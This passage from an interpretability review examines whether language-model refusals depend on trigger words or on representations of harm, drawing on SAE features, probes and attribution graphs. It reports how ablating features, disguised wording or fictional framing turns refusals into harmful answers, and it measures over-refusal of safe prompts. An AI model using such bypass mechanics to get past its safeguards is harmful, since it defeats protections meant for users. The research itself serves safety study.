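In Llama, the cosine between these directions was 0.45 at layer 12 and 0.27 at layer 27. In Qwen it rose from 0.42 to 0.69. A positive cosine means that $\mathbf{v}_{\text{harm}}\cdot\mathbf{f}$ is greater than $\mathbf{v}_{\text{harm}}\cdot\mathbf{g}$, so refusals extend further along the harm direction than harmful answers do, possibly because refusals often name the danger with words such as "illegal" or "harmful". If so, the harm direction may respond to talk about harm as well as to content that could cause it.

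Chua and colleagues repeated the measurements on Mistral, Phi and Gemma models. They concluded that harm and refusal are separate in the replies of all five families, but the 0.69 in Qwen makes this hard to accept without qualification. In the prompts, the separation was clearest in Llama and Gemma and weaker in Mistral and Qwen. Qwen's weaker separation fits poorly with the low cosines through most of its layers, but the comparison between families used only one selected layer per model.

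HARC itself is a fine-tuning method that connects the two directions. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosines between the model's activations and each direction, measured at the direction's own position, and let $m$ be a target value. Training on prompts minimizes

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max(0, m-p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, m-p_{\text{ref}}), \qquad L_{\text{harmless}} = \max(0, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

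Harmful prompts should activate both directions, and harmless prompts should activate neither. The method applies the same rule to replies. It also trains the model to refuse harmful prompts while keeping its answers to harmless prompts close to its original answers.

This training provides an indirect test of the word account. If the harmfulness direction mostly represented trigger words, tying refusal to it should make a model refuse more of XSTest's safe prompts. The refusal rates went the other way:

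| Model | Before training (%) | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | HARC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.9 | 23.9 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.1 | 33.9 | 2.6 |

Ordinary fine-tuning used the same training data, so the data alone can't explain the improvement. Keeping answers to harmless prompts close to the originals could prevent false refusals from increasing, but it would not obviously reduce them below the starting rate. The drop therefore suggests that the direction represents more than trigger words, but the evidence is weak because Chua and colleagues changed several parts of the training at once and updated the directions as the model learned. On CoCoNot, another test of over-refusal, the rate fell from 9.4% to 4.2% in Qwen but rose slightly in Llama, from 7.4% to 8.1%.

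## Sparse autoencoder features for words and for harms

The harmfulness and refusal directions can each mix harm with wording, topic and form. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split activations into finer parts, called features, and are trained without labels for harm. If one feature tracked the word "bomb" and another tracked the danger of answering, researchers could switch off each in turn to see which one refusal depends on.

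### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on activations from one place in a language model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. It learns a large dictionary of features. Each feature $i$ has a vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ that determines when it becomes active, and a vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ that it contributes to the reconstruction when it does. The SAE computes how active each feature is, then adds up the active ones:

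$$z_i = \sigma(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b}_0 + \sum_i z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}.$$

The function $\sigma$ turns low values into zero, which leaves only a few features active at any token. The number $b_i$ and the vector $\mathbf{b}_0$ are learned offsets, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the features miss. A common form of training minimizes

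$$\lVert\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i.$$

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, the second penalizes activity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The dictionary is much larger than the activation. For Gemma 2 2B, one common dictionary size is 16,384 features per layer, while the activation is a vector of 2,304 numbers.

Suppose a model refuses to answer "How do I kill a Python process?" and, at the end of the prompt, a feature for killing has a value of 2, one for programming has 5 and one for how-to questions has 3. A researcher can remove the killing feature by subtracting $2\,\mathbf{d}_{\text{kill}}$ and letting the model continue. If the refusal disappears, the model was using something this feature carried, and researchers usually infer what that was from the feature's label.

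### Labels and the examples behind them

Features have no labels when training ends, so researchers usually have a language model write them. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, describe the standard procedure in a 2025 report. Researchers give the model text that activates a feature strongly, less strongly and not at all, and the model writes a short description as the label. A model then uses the label to predict how strongly the feature will activate on other excerpts. The label's score is the rank correlation between those predictions and the true activations.

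A feature whose strongest examples all ask how to build bombs might get the label "requests to build weapons". The examples would look the same if the feature responded to the word "bomb", the topic of weapons or the danger of answering. Scoring the label on further excerpts helps only if they separate these three things, which mostly occur together in ordinary text. Some features also don't fit any label. *Mood Matters* (2026), a paper on how grammatical form affects safety, notes that feature interpretability depends on the SAE's sparsity and reconstruction error.

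Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a concrete warning about narrow sets of examples. In one public data set, the strongest examples for a certain feature all seemed to be about making bombs. The researchers then wrote more varied texts by hand and compared the feature's activation with its highest value in the public examples:

| Text | Activation (% of the highest public example) |
|---|---|
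| The username "@Ovo bombayrocks" | 114.9 |
| A question about what "bomb" means in slang | 113.5 |
| A request for a meme about the bomb emoji | 111.6 |
| Python code that defines a class called "Bomb" | 90.2 |
| "How to make a bomb" | 89.3 |

The username is the most informative case because it contains the letters of "bomb" but refers to a city. A feature that tracked danger should not respond more strongly to the username than to a request for bomb-making instructions.

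A second feature, labeled as a harmful-request feature, was harder to classify. It reached 78.8% for a question about making a bomb and 67.6% for one about making a chemical weapon, so it did not depend on the word "bomb". But it also reached 78.2% for a question about what *The Anarchist Cookbook* contains, and 88.5% for a computer command to display a file called "howtomakeabomb.txt". All four texts concern forbidden instructions. Anthropic's list for this feature has no harmless question in equally alarming words, such as how to detect a bomb, so it can't show whether the feature responds to the topic or the harm.

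Labels are also a poor guide to which features matter for refusal. Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for sets of features whose removal turned refusals into harmful answers. Some of these features had labels about harm and violence, but most had labels about programming or punctuation.

They then sorted Llama's features into five types of unsafe request, according to which requests activated each feature. Three annotators also sorted the features, using their labels and the examples that activated them most strongly. The annotators' majority choice matched the activation-based categories only 13.42% of the time. Part of the mismatch probably comes from the sorting rule, which counted any activation above zero, so a feature for commas would be assigned to every type of harm.

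### Checking a feature against the vocabulary

One way to identify a word feature needs no example texts at all. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared each feature with the model's token embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens before any layer has processed them. If $\mathbf{E}_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, the score

$$s_i(t) = \mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{E}_t$$

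estimates how strongly that token on its own would activate feature $i$. A feature whose highest-scoring tokens are "bomb", "Bomb" and "bombs" is a word feature, whatever its label. Liu and Deng counted a feature as tied to a group of tokens only if the top ten had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if a few tokens dominated the scores.

In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in the first layers passed this test, but almost none did after the first third of the model. In Gemma 2, the share was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again toward the end. Gemma uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens, so a late feature may pass because it makes the model output a word rather than because it detects one in the prompt.

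Passing the test in an early layer is good evidence that a feature is a word feature, but failing it in a later layer is only weak evidence that it isn't, because the model has transformed each word's signal by then. A feature at layer 20 could respond to every occurrence of "bomb" even though its vector no longer resembles the word's embedding.

Later features need a test with real prompts, such as the same harm in different words or languages. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) uses harmful queries in several languages and labels each query's language and whether the model's response was harmful. A feature tied to an English spelling should not activate when the query is in Korean. But the queries are all harmful, and the safety label describes the response, so a feature that follows this label may reflect whether the model refuses rather than how dangerous the request is. Translation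 also preserves the idea of a bomb along with the harm, so a feature that activates across languages may represent either one.

### Inserting a feature's strongest words into unrelated text

Token injection tests directly whether words alone are enough to activate a feature. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) developed it in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* to test features that other researchers had linked to reasoning. Written reasoning contains many words such as "wait" and "therefore", so a feature that responds only to those words can still activate on reasoning texts.

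They first chose the 100 features that differed most between reasoning texts and ordinary web text. For each feature, they found the tokens with the highest average activation and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They added three single tokens, or two short phrases, or tokens together with the words that usually precede them. The effect size was

$$d = \frac{\text{mean activation with insertion} - \text{mean activation without}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}.$$

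They called an effect of at least 0.8 large, 0.5 to 0.8 medium and 0.2 to 0.5 small, and classified each feature by its strongest result. These are the results for three models on one set of mathematical reasoning texts:

| Model and layer | Large (%) | Medium (%) | Small (%) | Negligible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
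| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |

Across 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, inserted tokens activated 45% to 90% of the features, counting small effects. In the 14 combinations the paper reports in most detail, the tokens had large effects on 23% to 66% of the features. The researchers did not insert neutral words for comparison, so some of these features may respond to any out-of-place word.

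Gemini 3 Pro then put the features with negligible effects through a harder test. It guessed what each one detected, wrote non-reasoning texts that should activate it, and reworded reasoning texts so that they should not. Within ten rounds, it found counterexamples for all 248 features tested. This is a very strict standard, because a feature could have a few counterexamples and still follow reasoning most of the time.

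#### Why sparsity could favor words

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect word features. Suppose an activation consists of a cue that is always the same, such as the word "wait", and a remainder that varies from text to text:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}.$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the direction of the cue, and $\mathbf{g}$ is random, with an expected squared length of 1 spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. Even if the SAE has a feature for each of these directions, the penalty on activity lowers each value by $\lambda/2$ and sets values smaller than that to zero.

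Take $a = b = 1$, 100 other directions and $\lambda = 0.4$. The cue shrinks from 1 to 0.8. Each of the other values is typically about 0.1, below the threshold of 0.2, so most of them vanish. The SAE keeps 64% of the cue's squared length and about 1% of the remainder's. In general, the expected squared length that survives from the remainder is at most

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b},$$

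which falls very quickly as the number of directions grows.

The same could happen to harm. The word "bomb" is a compact cue, while the harms of fraud, poisoning and blackmail may have little in common inside the model. The calculation depends on an assumption about whether they do, which needs to be tested empirically.

#### Extending the test to harm features

Ma and colleagues tested token injection only on features for reasoning, so applying it to harm features would extend their work. A researcher could take a feature labeled "harmful request", find the words that activate it most in harmful prompts, and insert them into a recipe or a weather report. These texts are better choices than another request, because inserting the words into a request could also raise the model's estimate of harm.

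The experiment also needs harmful requests without trigger words, such as the question about the roommate's tea. A feature that responds to harm should be active for the tea question and inactive for the recipe, and the reverse should hold for a feature that responds to words. A feature active for both may respond to words and to harm, and both could contribute to its effect on refusal.

### From harm features to refusal features

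Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used features to look for a path from harm to refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In each layer, they selected the ten features whose vectors were most closely aligned with the refusal direction. They then used a fast approximation of activation patching to estimate how much each feature affected the first word of the reply, and kept the 20 with the largest estimated effects.

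They repeated this for seven categories of harm, including fraud, physical harm and adult content. They classed features that appeared in the sets for all seven categories as refusal features, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama, and those that appeared in only some sets as harm features. They did not rely on labels for this division, and one of the refusal features they list for Llama has the label "references to advertising and promotional content".

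To test for a path, they multiplied the harm features' activations by −3 and measured the refusal features at the template tokens, where refusal features are most active. With $A$ as the refusal features' normal activation and $A'$ as their activation after the intervention, the suppression rate is $(A - A')/A$. For comparison, they did the same with random sets 100 times as large:

| Model | Suppression, harm features | Suppression, random features | Fall in probability of "I", harm features | Fall in probability of "I", random features |
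|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Refusals in these models usually begin with the word "I". Suppressing the harm features removed about half of the refusal features' activity, much more than suppressing random features did. This is good evidence that the harm features help activate the refusal features.

The comparison with random features makes the effect look cleaner than it is. The harm features came from a pool chosen for its similarity to the refusal direction, and their average cosine with that direction was 0.19, not far below the refusal features' 0.23. Multiplying them by −3 therefore also pushes the activation directly away from refusal. Random features don't do this on average, and most are inactive on any given prompt, so multiplying those changes nothing. Features with the same similarity to the refusal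 direction but no connection to harm would be a better control.

#### What the harm features respond to

The harm features that lead to refusal could still be responding to particular words. Yeo and colleagues looked for the token outside the template where each harm feature mattered most, and it was often the harmful word itself. For example, a feature labeled as relating to risky behavior peaked on "overdosing". These features were also strongly active at the template tokens, where the model has read the whole request. They may therefore carry information beyond the harmful word, but the experiment doesn't establish whether they do.

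The rule for dividing features into groups would place a representation of harm in general among the refusal features, because it would be active for fraud, violence and every other category. The features left in the harm group are specific to certain categories, and categories differ in vocabulary as well as in the kind of harm. Even a perfect result with these features could not show that refusal depends on a general estimate of harm.

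Another experiment in the paper gives a partial test with the same harm in other words. It used harmful requests that someone had rephrased to sound innocent, and GPT-4o turned them back into openly harmful ones. A question about how an "unauthorized person" might "breach" an account, for instance, became one about hacking it illegally. The table gives the relative fall in activation from the open version to the disguised one:

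| Model | Disguised version answered: refusal features | Disguised version answered: harm features | Disguised version refused: refusal features | Disguised version refused: harm features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In Gemma, the harm features lost about half their activation when milder wording led the model to answer, and 30% even when it still refused. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to the features' sensitivity to particular tokens, since the milder wording often replaced a harmful verb. Llama's harm features hardly changed, although the activation of its refusal features fell by 40%. This fits the earlier evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

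However, GPT-4o did not always keep the harm constant. One disguised request asked for a tool to collect TikTok videos "for data analysis purposes", while the open version asked for "unauthorized data collection" with a tool for "illicit" extraction. The open version is more harmful as well as blunter, so part of the fall could reflect a difference in harm.

Appending a phrase that framed a harmful request as fiction or satire also reduced the activation of the refusal features, by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, a single word suggesting fiction caused most of the drop, and suppressing the harm features afterwards had little further effect. The word may have suppressed the refusal features directly, or the model may have represented a fictional account as less dangerous.

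### Detecting harmful intent

If an SAE isolated harm in a few features, a probe that used only those features should detect harm in unfamiliar prompts. It would have fewer accidental cues to learn from than an ordinary linear probe, which uses the whole activation. Yeo and colleagues seem to confirm this and Smith and colleagues found the reverse, but the two groups labeled different things.

Yeo and colleagues trained probes on plain harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on other plain harmful requests and on disguised ones that the model had answered. They labeled the disguised requests harmless because the model had not refused them. The last column below reverses the accuracy on these requests to give the share that each probe flagged as harmful:

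| Model | Probe | Correct on plain harmful requests | Correct on disguised requests, by the paper's labels | Disguised requests flagged as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Whole activation | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Refusal features | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Whole activation | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Refusal features | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.34 |

The ordinary probe on Llama scored only 3% on the disguised requests because it flagged 97% of them, and those requests were in fact harmful. It detected harm far better than the probe on refusal features did. The sparse probes were better at predicting whether the model would refuse, as features chosen for their effect on refusal should be. This is useful, but it isn't evidence that SAE features capture harm.

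Smith and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with harmful requests from HarmBench and harmless ones from Alpaca, some of them inside jailbreaks. They kept the label "harmful" even when a jailbreak succeeded. They also placed harmful text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words. The test prompts came from other collections and used new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

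A linear probe on the whole activation had an AUROC above 0.999 on this unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training data. About 20 features together could fit the training data, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half of the gap.

The harmless tasks make this result better evidence about the role of trigger words than most probe results. A request to count the words in a harmful text contains all of the text's alarming vocabulary, so a probe that responded only to such words would flag it. The probe could still have learned to recognize instructions to process a text, although the test instructions differed from those in the training data.

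Smith and colleagues suggest several reasons why the features did worse. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe adds up many narrower concepts. The concept may exist but be missing from the SAE's dictionary. Or the dictionary may represent accidental cues just as well as real ones. The first possibility matters most for whether refusal rests on words or on harm, because a sum of hundreds of features for alarming words and topics could also look like a single harm direction.

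The SAEs did help reveal accidental differences between the two original collections. A feature for question marks was among those that best separated them, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The researchers removed this and other differences in format before training the final probes, which probably made the linear probe more reliable too. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could uncover accidental cues about as well as SAEs.

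Later work on jailbreaks supports the negative result. *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?* (Rahman) compares eight detection methods on four models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. SAE features did worse than linear probes on every model, and wider SAEs and more flexible classifiers did not close the gap.

### Split, absorbed and missing features

Even if a model had a clear representation of harm, an SAE might not have a single feature for it. One reason is feature splitting. A small dictionary may have one feature for weapons, while a larger one has separate features for guns, knives and explosives. A general harm feature could split in the same way into features for fraud, poisoning and threats. Each would respond to a narrow set of requests with its own vocabulary, so it would look like a word feature when tested alone.

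Feature absorption is a subtler problem, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one. Let $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ be perpendicular unit vectors for the word "bomb" and for harm, so that a harmful request about bombs has the activation $\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d}$. An SAE with separate features for the word and the harm needs a total activity of 2 to reconstruct it. One combined feature along $(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{d})/\sqrt{2}$ needs only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the sparsity penalty favors the combined feature if the word and the harm usually occur together.

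The general harm feature would then not activate on requests about bombs, although it activated on other dangerous requests. A researcher might conclude that the model had failed to detect the harm. Removing the "bomb" feature would also remove the harm signal it had absorbed, so a drop in refusals would look like proof that the model relied on the word.

SAE features don't capture all the information in a model's activations. When Smith and colleagues trained a probe on an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, performance fell by only about 0.002 on familiar data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data. The reconstruction error therefore contained information that helped the probe recognize harm in new prompts. Removing features leaves that information in place, because researchers usually add the error back so that the model can work normally.

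SAEs also lose some of the refusal direction when they reconstruct it. Yeo and colleagues used Gemma SAEs trained on the base model, before it learned to refuse, and the reconstructed direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original. Training the SAEs further on chat data raised this to 0.98.

Nobody has a list of a real model's true features, so it is hard to know how much an SAE misses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made artificial activations from features they had chosen, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose, but the result means that failing to find a harm feature in a dictionary is weak evidence that the model has no representation of harm.

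### Redundant features

Removing a feature may have no effect on refusal because another feature takes its place. Prakash and colleagues found signs of this in the sets of features whose removal ended refusals. Many of those features, 1,656 in Gemma and 77 in Llama, were inactive on the prompts. When the researchers removed only the active features instead of the whole set, the number of harmful answers dropped from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama. The inactive features had apparently become active once the others were gone, since removing them would otherwise have made no difference.

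In Llama, 74% of the redundant features switched on at special tokens, nearly always the one that marks the beginning of the text. A vector at that position cannot depend on the request, which comes later, so the intervention itself must have switched these features on, not a word or a harm in the prompt. Studying them may therefore reveal more about how the model reacts to damage than about how it normally decides to refuse.

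A feature's effect on safety does not prove that it represents either words or harm, because features that ignore the content of a request can also change a model's safety. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) selects features to steer to defend a model against jailbreaks, and often needs tens or hundreds of them. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) repeated the selection on an eight-billion-parameter reasoning model and examined 25 of the chosen features. Of these, 21 scored zero on a measure of context dependence and typically responded to a token's position. Steering those 21 protected the model against an unfamiliar jailbreak, while steering the other four, which responded to content, gave almost no protection.

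#### Whether word features are necessary

The clearest evidence on redundancy comes from features that respond to a single word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed such features from Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek models and measured the score each model gave that word as the next token. In 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE, the score fell significantly more than after removing other features of similar strength. Removing features in late layers changed the output directly, while removing them in early layers mainly disrupted the layers that followed.

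The effect of removing a feature depended on the SAE. After removing one, the researchers measured the word's rank among possible next tokens at the same layer. With the Llama Scope SAEs, the rank stayed within twice its earlier value 96% to 98% of the time, so other features at that layer could largely make up for the loss. With Gemma Scope on the Gemma 2 models, the rank stayed within that limit only 62% to 71% of the time. Results also differed between two kinds of SAE trained on the same Gemma models, so the language model can't be the only cause of the variation.

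Cho and colleagues measured whether a model would write a word, not whether it would refuse. Deleting a "bomb" feature could make the model less likely to write "bomb" and leave its refusal unchanged, or the reverse. Their result still complicates Yeo and colleagues' comparison of Gemma and Llama, which used SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. Llama's harm features changed less with wording, and suppressing them alone rarely stopped refusals. This could be because Llama's representation of harm depends less on words, or because its SAEs spread the same information over more features. Repeating the experiment with two kinds of SAE on the same model would help decide between these explanations.

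## Tracing one refusal from its words to its first token

Removing features can show that refusal depends on them, but not how the model gets from the words of a request to a refusal. An attribution graph estimates that path for a single prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, and its edges are estimates of how much each node contributed to the next. A researcher can therefore check whether the path starts from one word, from a combination of words, or from something the model inferred about the request. Anthropic researchers published the method in 2025 and used it on several refusals by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in October 2024.

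### Building the graph

SAE features describe what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore trained a transcoder, which imitates a computation instead of rewriting an activation. It receives the same input as the model's MLPs and learns to produce the same output using sparse features. In their cross-layer version, feature $i$ reads the residual stream at one layer, $k_i$, and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

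$$z_i = \sigma(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}^{(k_i)}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{(l)} = \sum_{i:\,k_i \le l} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i^{(l)}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature's activation, $\mathbf{d}_i^{(l)}$ is what it adds at layer $l$, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{(l)}$ is the estimate of the MLP's output at that layer. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token. Its normalized reconstruction error was 21.7%.

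For a given prompt, the researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder. They add an error node wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, and they hold the attention weights at the values the original model computed. The replacement model then produces exactly the original output on that prompt, though it may compute that output differently.

Holding attention fixed also makes the effect of one feature on another linear. If $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$, the edge between them and the total input to $t$ are

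$$A_{s\to t} = z_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}.$$

Feature $t$ becomes active only if $h_t$ passes a threshold. Suppose a feature for making bombs has a threshold of 3 and receives 2 from "bomb", 1.2 from "make" and 0.8 from an error node. The total of 4 activates it. It would receive only 2.8 without "make" and 2 without "bomb", so it needs both words even though "bomb" has the larger edge. The size of an edge therefore doesn't show whether the feature would have been active without that edge.

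Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers keep only the nodes with the most influence on the output. They convert the inputs to each node into shares that add up to 1, ignoring their signs, and multiply the shares along each path. If "bomb" supplies 0.5 of the input to the feature for making bombs, and that feature supplies 0.6 of the input to a harmful-request feature, the path has a strength of 0.3. With all the shares in a matrix $S$, the influence over paths of every length is

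$$B = S + S^2 + S^3 + \dots = (I-S)^{-1} - I.$$

Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behavior that the graph explains.

Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate part of the grouping. It also describes circuit-tracer and Neuronpedia, open tools for computing and viewing graphs of selected models.

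The graph describes the replacement model, so applying it to the original model is a hypothesis. To test it, researchers change a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the reply change as the graph predicts. Across pairs of features, Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect on the second feature of ablating the first. Predictions were much worse for effects many layers away.

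### An advertisement for bleach and ammonia

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. The model refused, although it would write an advertisement for either substance alone. Its refusals usually begin with "I", so the researchers traced the attribution graph back from that token.

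Features for the words "clean", "bleach" and "ammonia" fed into features for the dangers of mixing cleaning products. These activated features for harmful requests, then features for refusing, and finally features for beginning a refusal with "I". Features for a conversation between a user and an assistant also contributed. The graph also included features for warning the user, but the assistant and refusal features suppressed them.

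The researchers then suppressed three groups in turn by setting their activations to negative multiples of the normal values. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports these replies:

| Features suppressed | Reply |
|---|---|
| Dangers of mixing bleach and ammonia | The advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | Closer to a public safety notice than an advertisement |
| Conversation between user and assistant | An immediate warning instead of a refusal |

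The late warning in the first reply probably appeared because the researchers did not suppress the danger features on the words of the reply, which also mentioned both substances. Setting the features to negative values does more than remove them, so the experiment is stronger evidence that they can control the refusal than that removing them would prevent it.

No single word can explain this refusal, because if "bleach" or "ammonia" were enough, the model would also refuse to advertise that substance alone. The suppression experiment counts against the possibility that each word adds a little toward refusal and only the two together pass the threshold. When the researchers suppressed the danger features, the refusal ended, although the features for the individual words were still active.

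A learned combination of words is harder to rule out. "Bleach" and "ammonia" often appear together in warnings, so the model may have learned to treat the pair as a trigger. The danger features also respond to related products such as vinegar, but they could still amount to a list of combinations. However, when the researchers suppressed the harmful-request features, the model still explained the danger, so it had information about the consequences and not just a link from two words to a refusal.

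It is still unclear whether the danger features depend on what the user wants done. Two minimal pairs would help test this. One would use a request for a poster warning people not to clean with bleach and ammonia, which contains both words but would prevent harm. The other would use a request for an equally harmful advertisement that identifies the two products only by their packaging. Lindsey and colleagues don't report either test.

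#### Connections across many prompts

A transcoder also makes it possible to estimate connections that hold beyond one prompt. The raw connection $V_{ij}$ from feature $i$ to feature $j$ can be large even if the two are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore weight it by how the features behave on real text:

$$V_{ij}\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}.$$

Lindsey and colleagues followed these connections back from a harmful-request feature and found features for particular subjects, including assassination, blackmail and criminals. These subject features are mostly active on ordinary text, whereas harmful-request features are mostly active when a user asks an assistant for something inappropriate. Transcoders trained only on pretraining text had very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that a model learns about many separate harms during pretraining,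 and that later training connects them to more general features that lead to refusal. This fits Weng and colleagues' comparison of models before and after post-training.

The general features could combine information about many harms or about many alarming words, since a label such as "blackmail" fits both the word and the act. Lindsey and colleagues also computed graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts and found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals. These features formed several loose groups, which suggests a more complicated mechanism than a single feature or direction separating harmful requests from harmless ones.

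### Recognizing a bomb without recognizing the request

In the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal to explain how to make a bomb, the main path from "bomb" to the refusal also depended on the verb, even though such a direct question seems a likely case for a trigger word. Features for bombs and weapons combined with "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These led to features for dangerous weapon requests, and then to harmful-request and refusal features.

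Lindsey and colleagues compared this with a harmful prompt that the model began to answer. Features for bombs were active at the start of the reply, but features for making a bomb were not. The two features that most plausibly represented harmful requests reached only about 30% and 10% of the highest activation they had reached on the direct question. The researchers inferred that the model had represented the subject but had not combined it with the request for instructions.

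The researchers tested this by strengthening features at the word "bomb". Activating a feature for making a bomb at ten times its usual strength raised the harmful-request features to 70% of their level on the direct question. The probability that the model would continue with "I" and refuse rose to 85%. General features for "bomb" had much less effect. Even at 50 times their usual strength, they raised the harmful-request features to 22% and the probability of refusal to 6%, and they did not make refusal the most likely response at any strength tested.

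The word was present and the model had recognized it, yet amplifying it rarely produced a refusal, which is good evidence that the word alone did not control refusal here. The case also shows how a model can answer a harmful request because it has misunderstood what the user wants, a failure that Uppaal and colleagues could detect only from outside the model.

The feature for making a bomb lies closer to refusal in the graph than the general features do, and that alone might give it a larger effect. A fairer comparison would use a feature at a similar depth that represents defusing or detecting bombs. If that feature rarely caused refusal, the difference would be more clearly due to the harm of the request.

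"Make a bomb" could also be a trigger phrase. "How do I make a bath bomb?" contains almost the same words but asks for a harmless recipe. If the feature for making a bomb stayed inactive on that question, it would have to depend on more than the words "make" and "bomb". If the harmful-request features were active and the model refused, that would instead be evidence that it had learned to react to the phrase.

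### A harmless question with the word spelled out

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "How do I detect a bomb?" but refused "How do I detect a B O M B?" The two questions differ only in spelling. Researchers at Anthropic found this refusal because of an unexpected attribution graph, which they described in April 2025 as preliminary work.

The researchers traced the model's refusal of a request to make a bomb, where the word "bomb" was spelled out. The model combined the letters into the concept of a bomb, but the graph contained no features specifically for making one. The bomb features led directly to harmful-request features, and "make" contributed only weakly to one of them.

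If the verb mattered so little, changing it should not have changed the response. The researchers replaced "make" with "detect", and the model still refused. Its reply even implied that the user had asked how to create explosives. They then tried the shorter question about detection, with the same result:

| What the user asks | "Bomb" written normally | "Bomb" spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| How to make one | Refused | Refused |
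| How to detect one | Answered | Refused |

The response depended on how harmful the request was when the word was spelled normally, but not when it was spelled out. The graph had led the researchers to a prediction about behavior that they could check without looking inside the model. Producing such predictions is probably the best use of the method in these cases.

The graph did not show why the model refused. One bomb feature seemed to activate several harmful-request features, but it was more active on the normally spelled question about detection, which the model answered, so it cannot explain the refusal by itself. Tracing back from the earliest harmful-request features led mostly to error nodes, which have no inputs to follow.

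Anthropic's researchers speculate that spelled-out words resemble jailbreaks that the model learned to refuse in training, but they found no feature for disguised text that would support this. Even if they are right, the refusal may still depend on the model's estimate of harm, $h$. People sometimes spell words out to avoid filters, so unusual spelling could raise $h$ as an alarming word does. Asking "How do I detect a F L O O D?" would test whether spelling alone activates harmful-request features or does so only with an alarming subject.

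#### Why the reply mentioned creating explosives

The researchers made a second graph for the word "creating" in the mistaken reply. It suggested that the model had combined the concept of a bomb with a tendency to name something it would refuse to do. When they suppressed the features for saying "bomb", the reply instead declined to help identify or detect specific people. When they suppressed the refusal features, the reply named "bomb detection", which the user had asked about.

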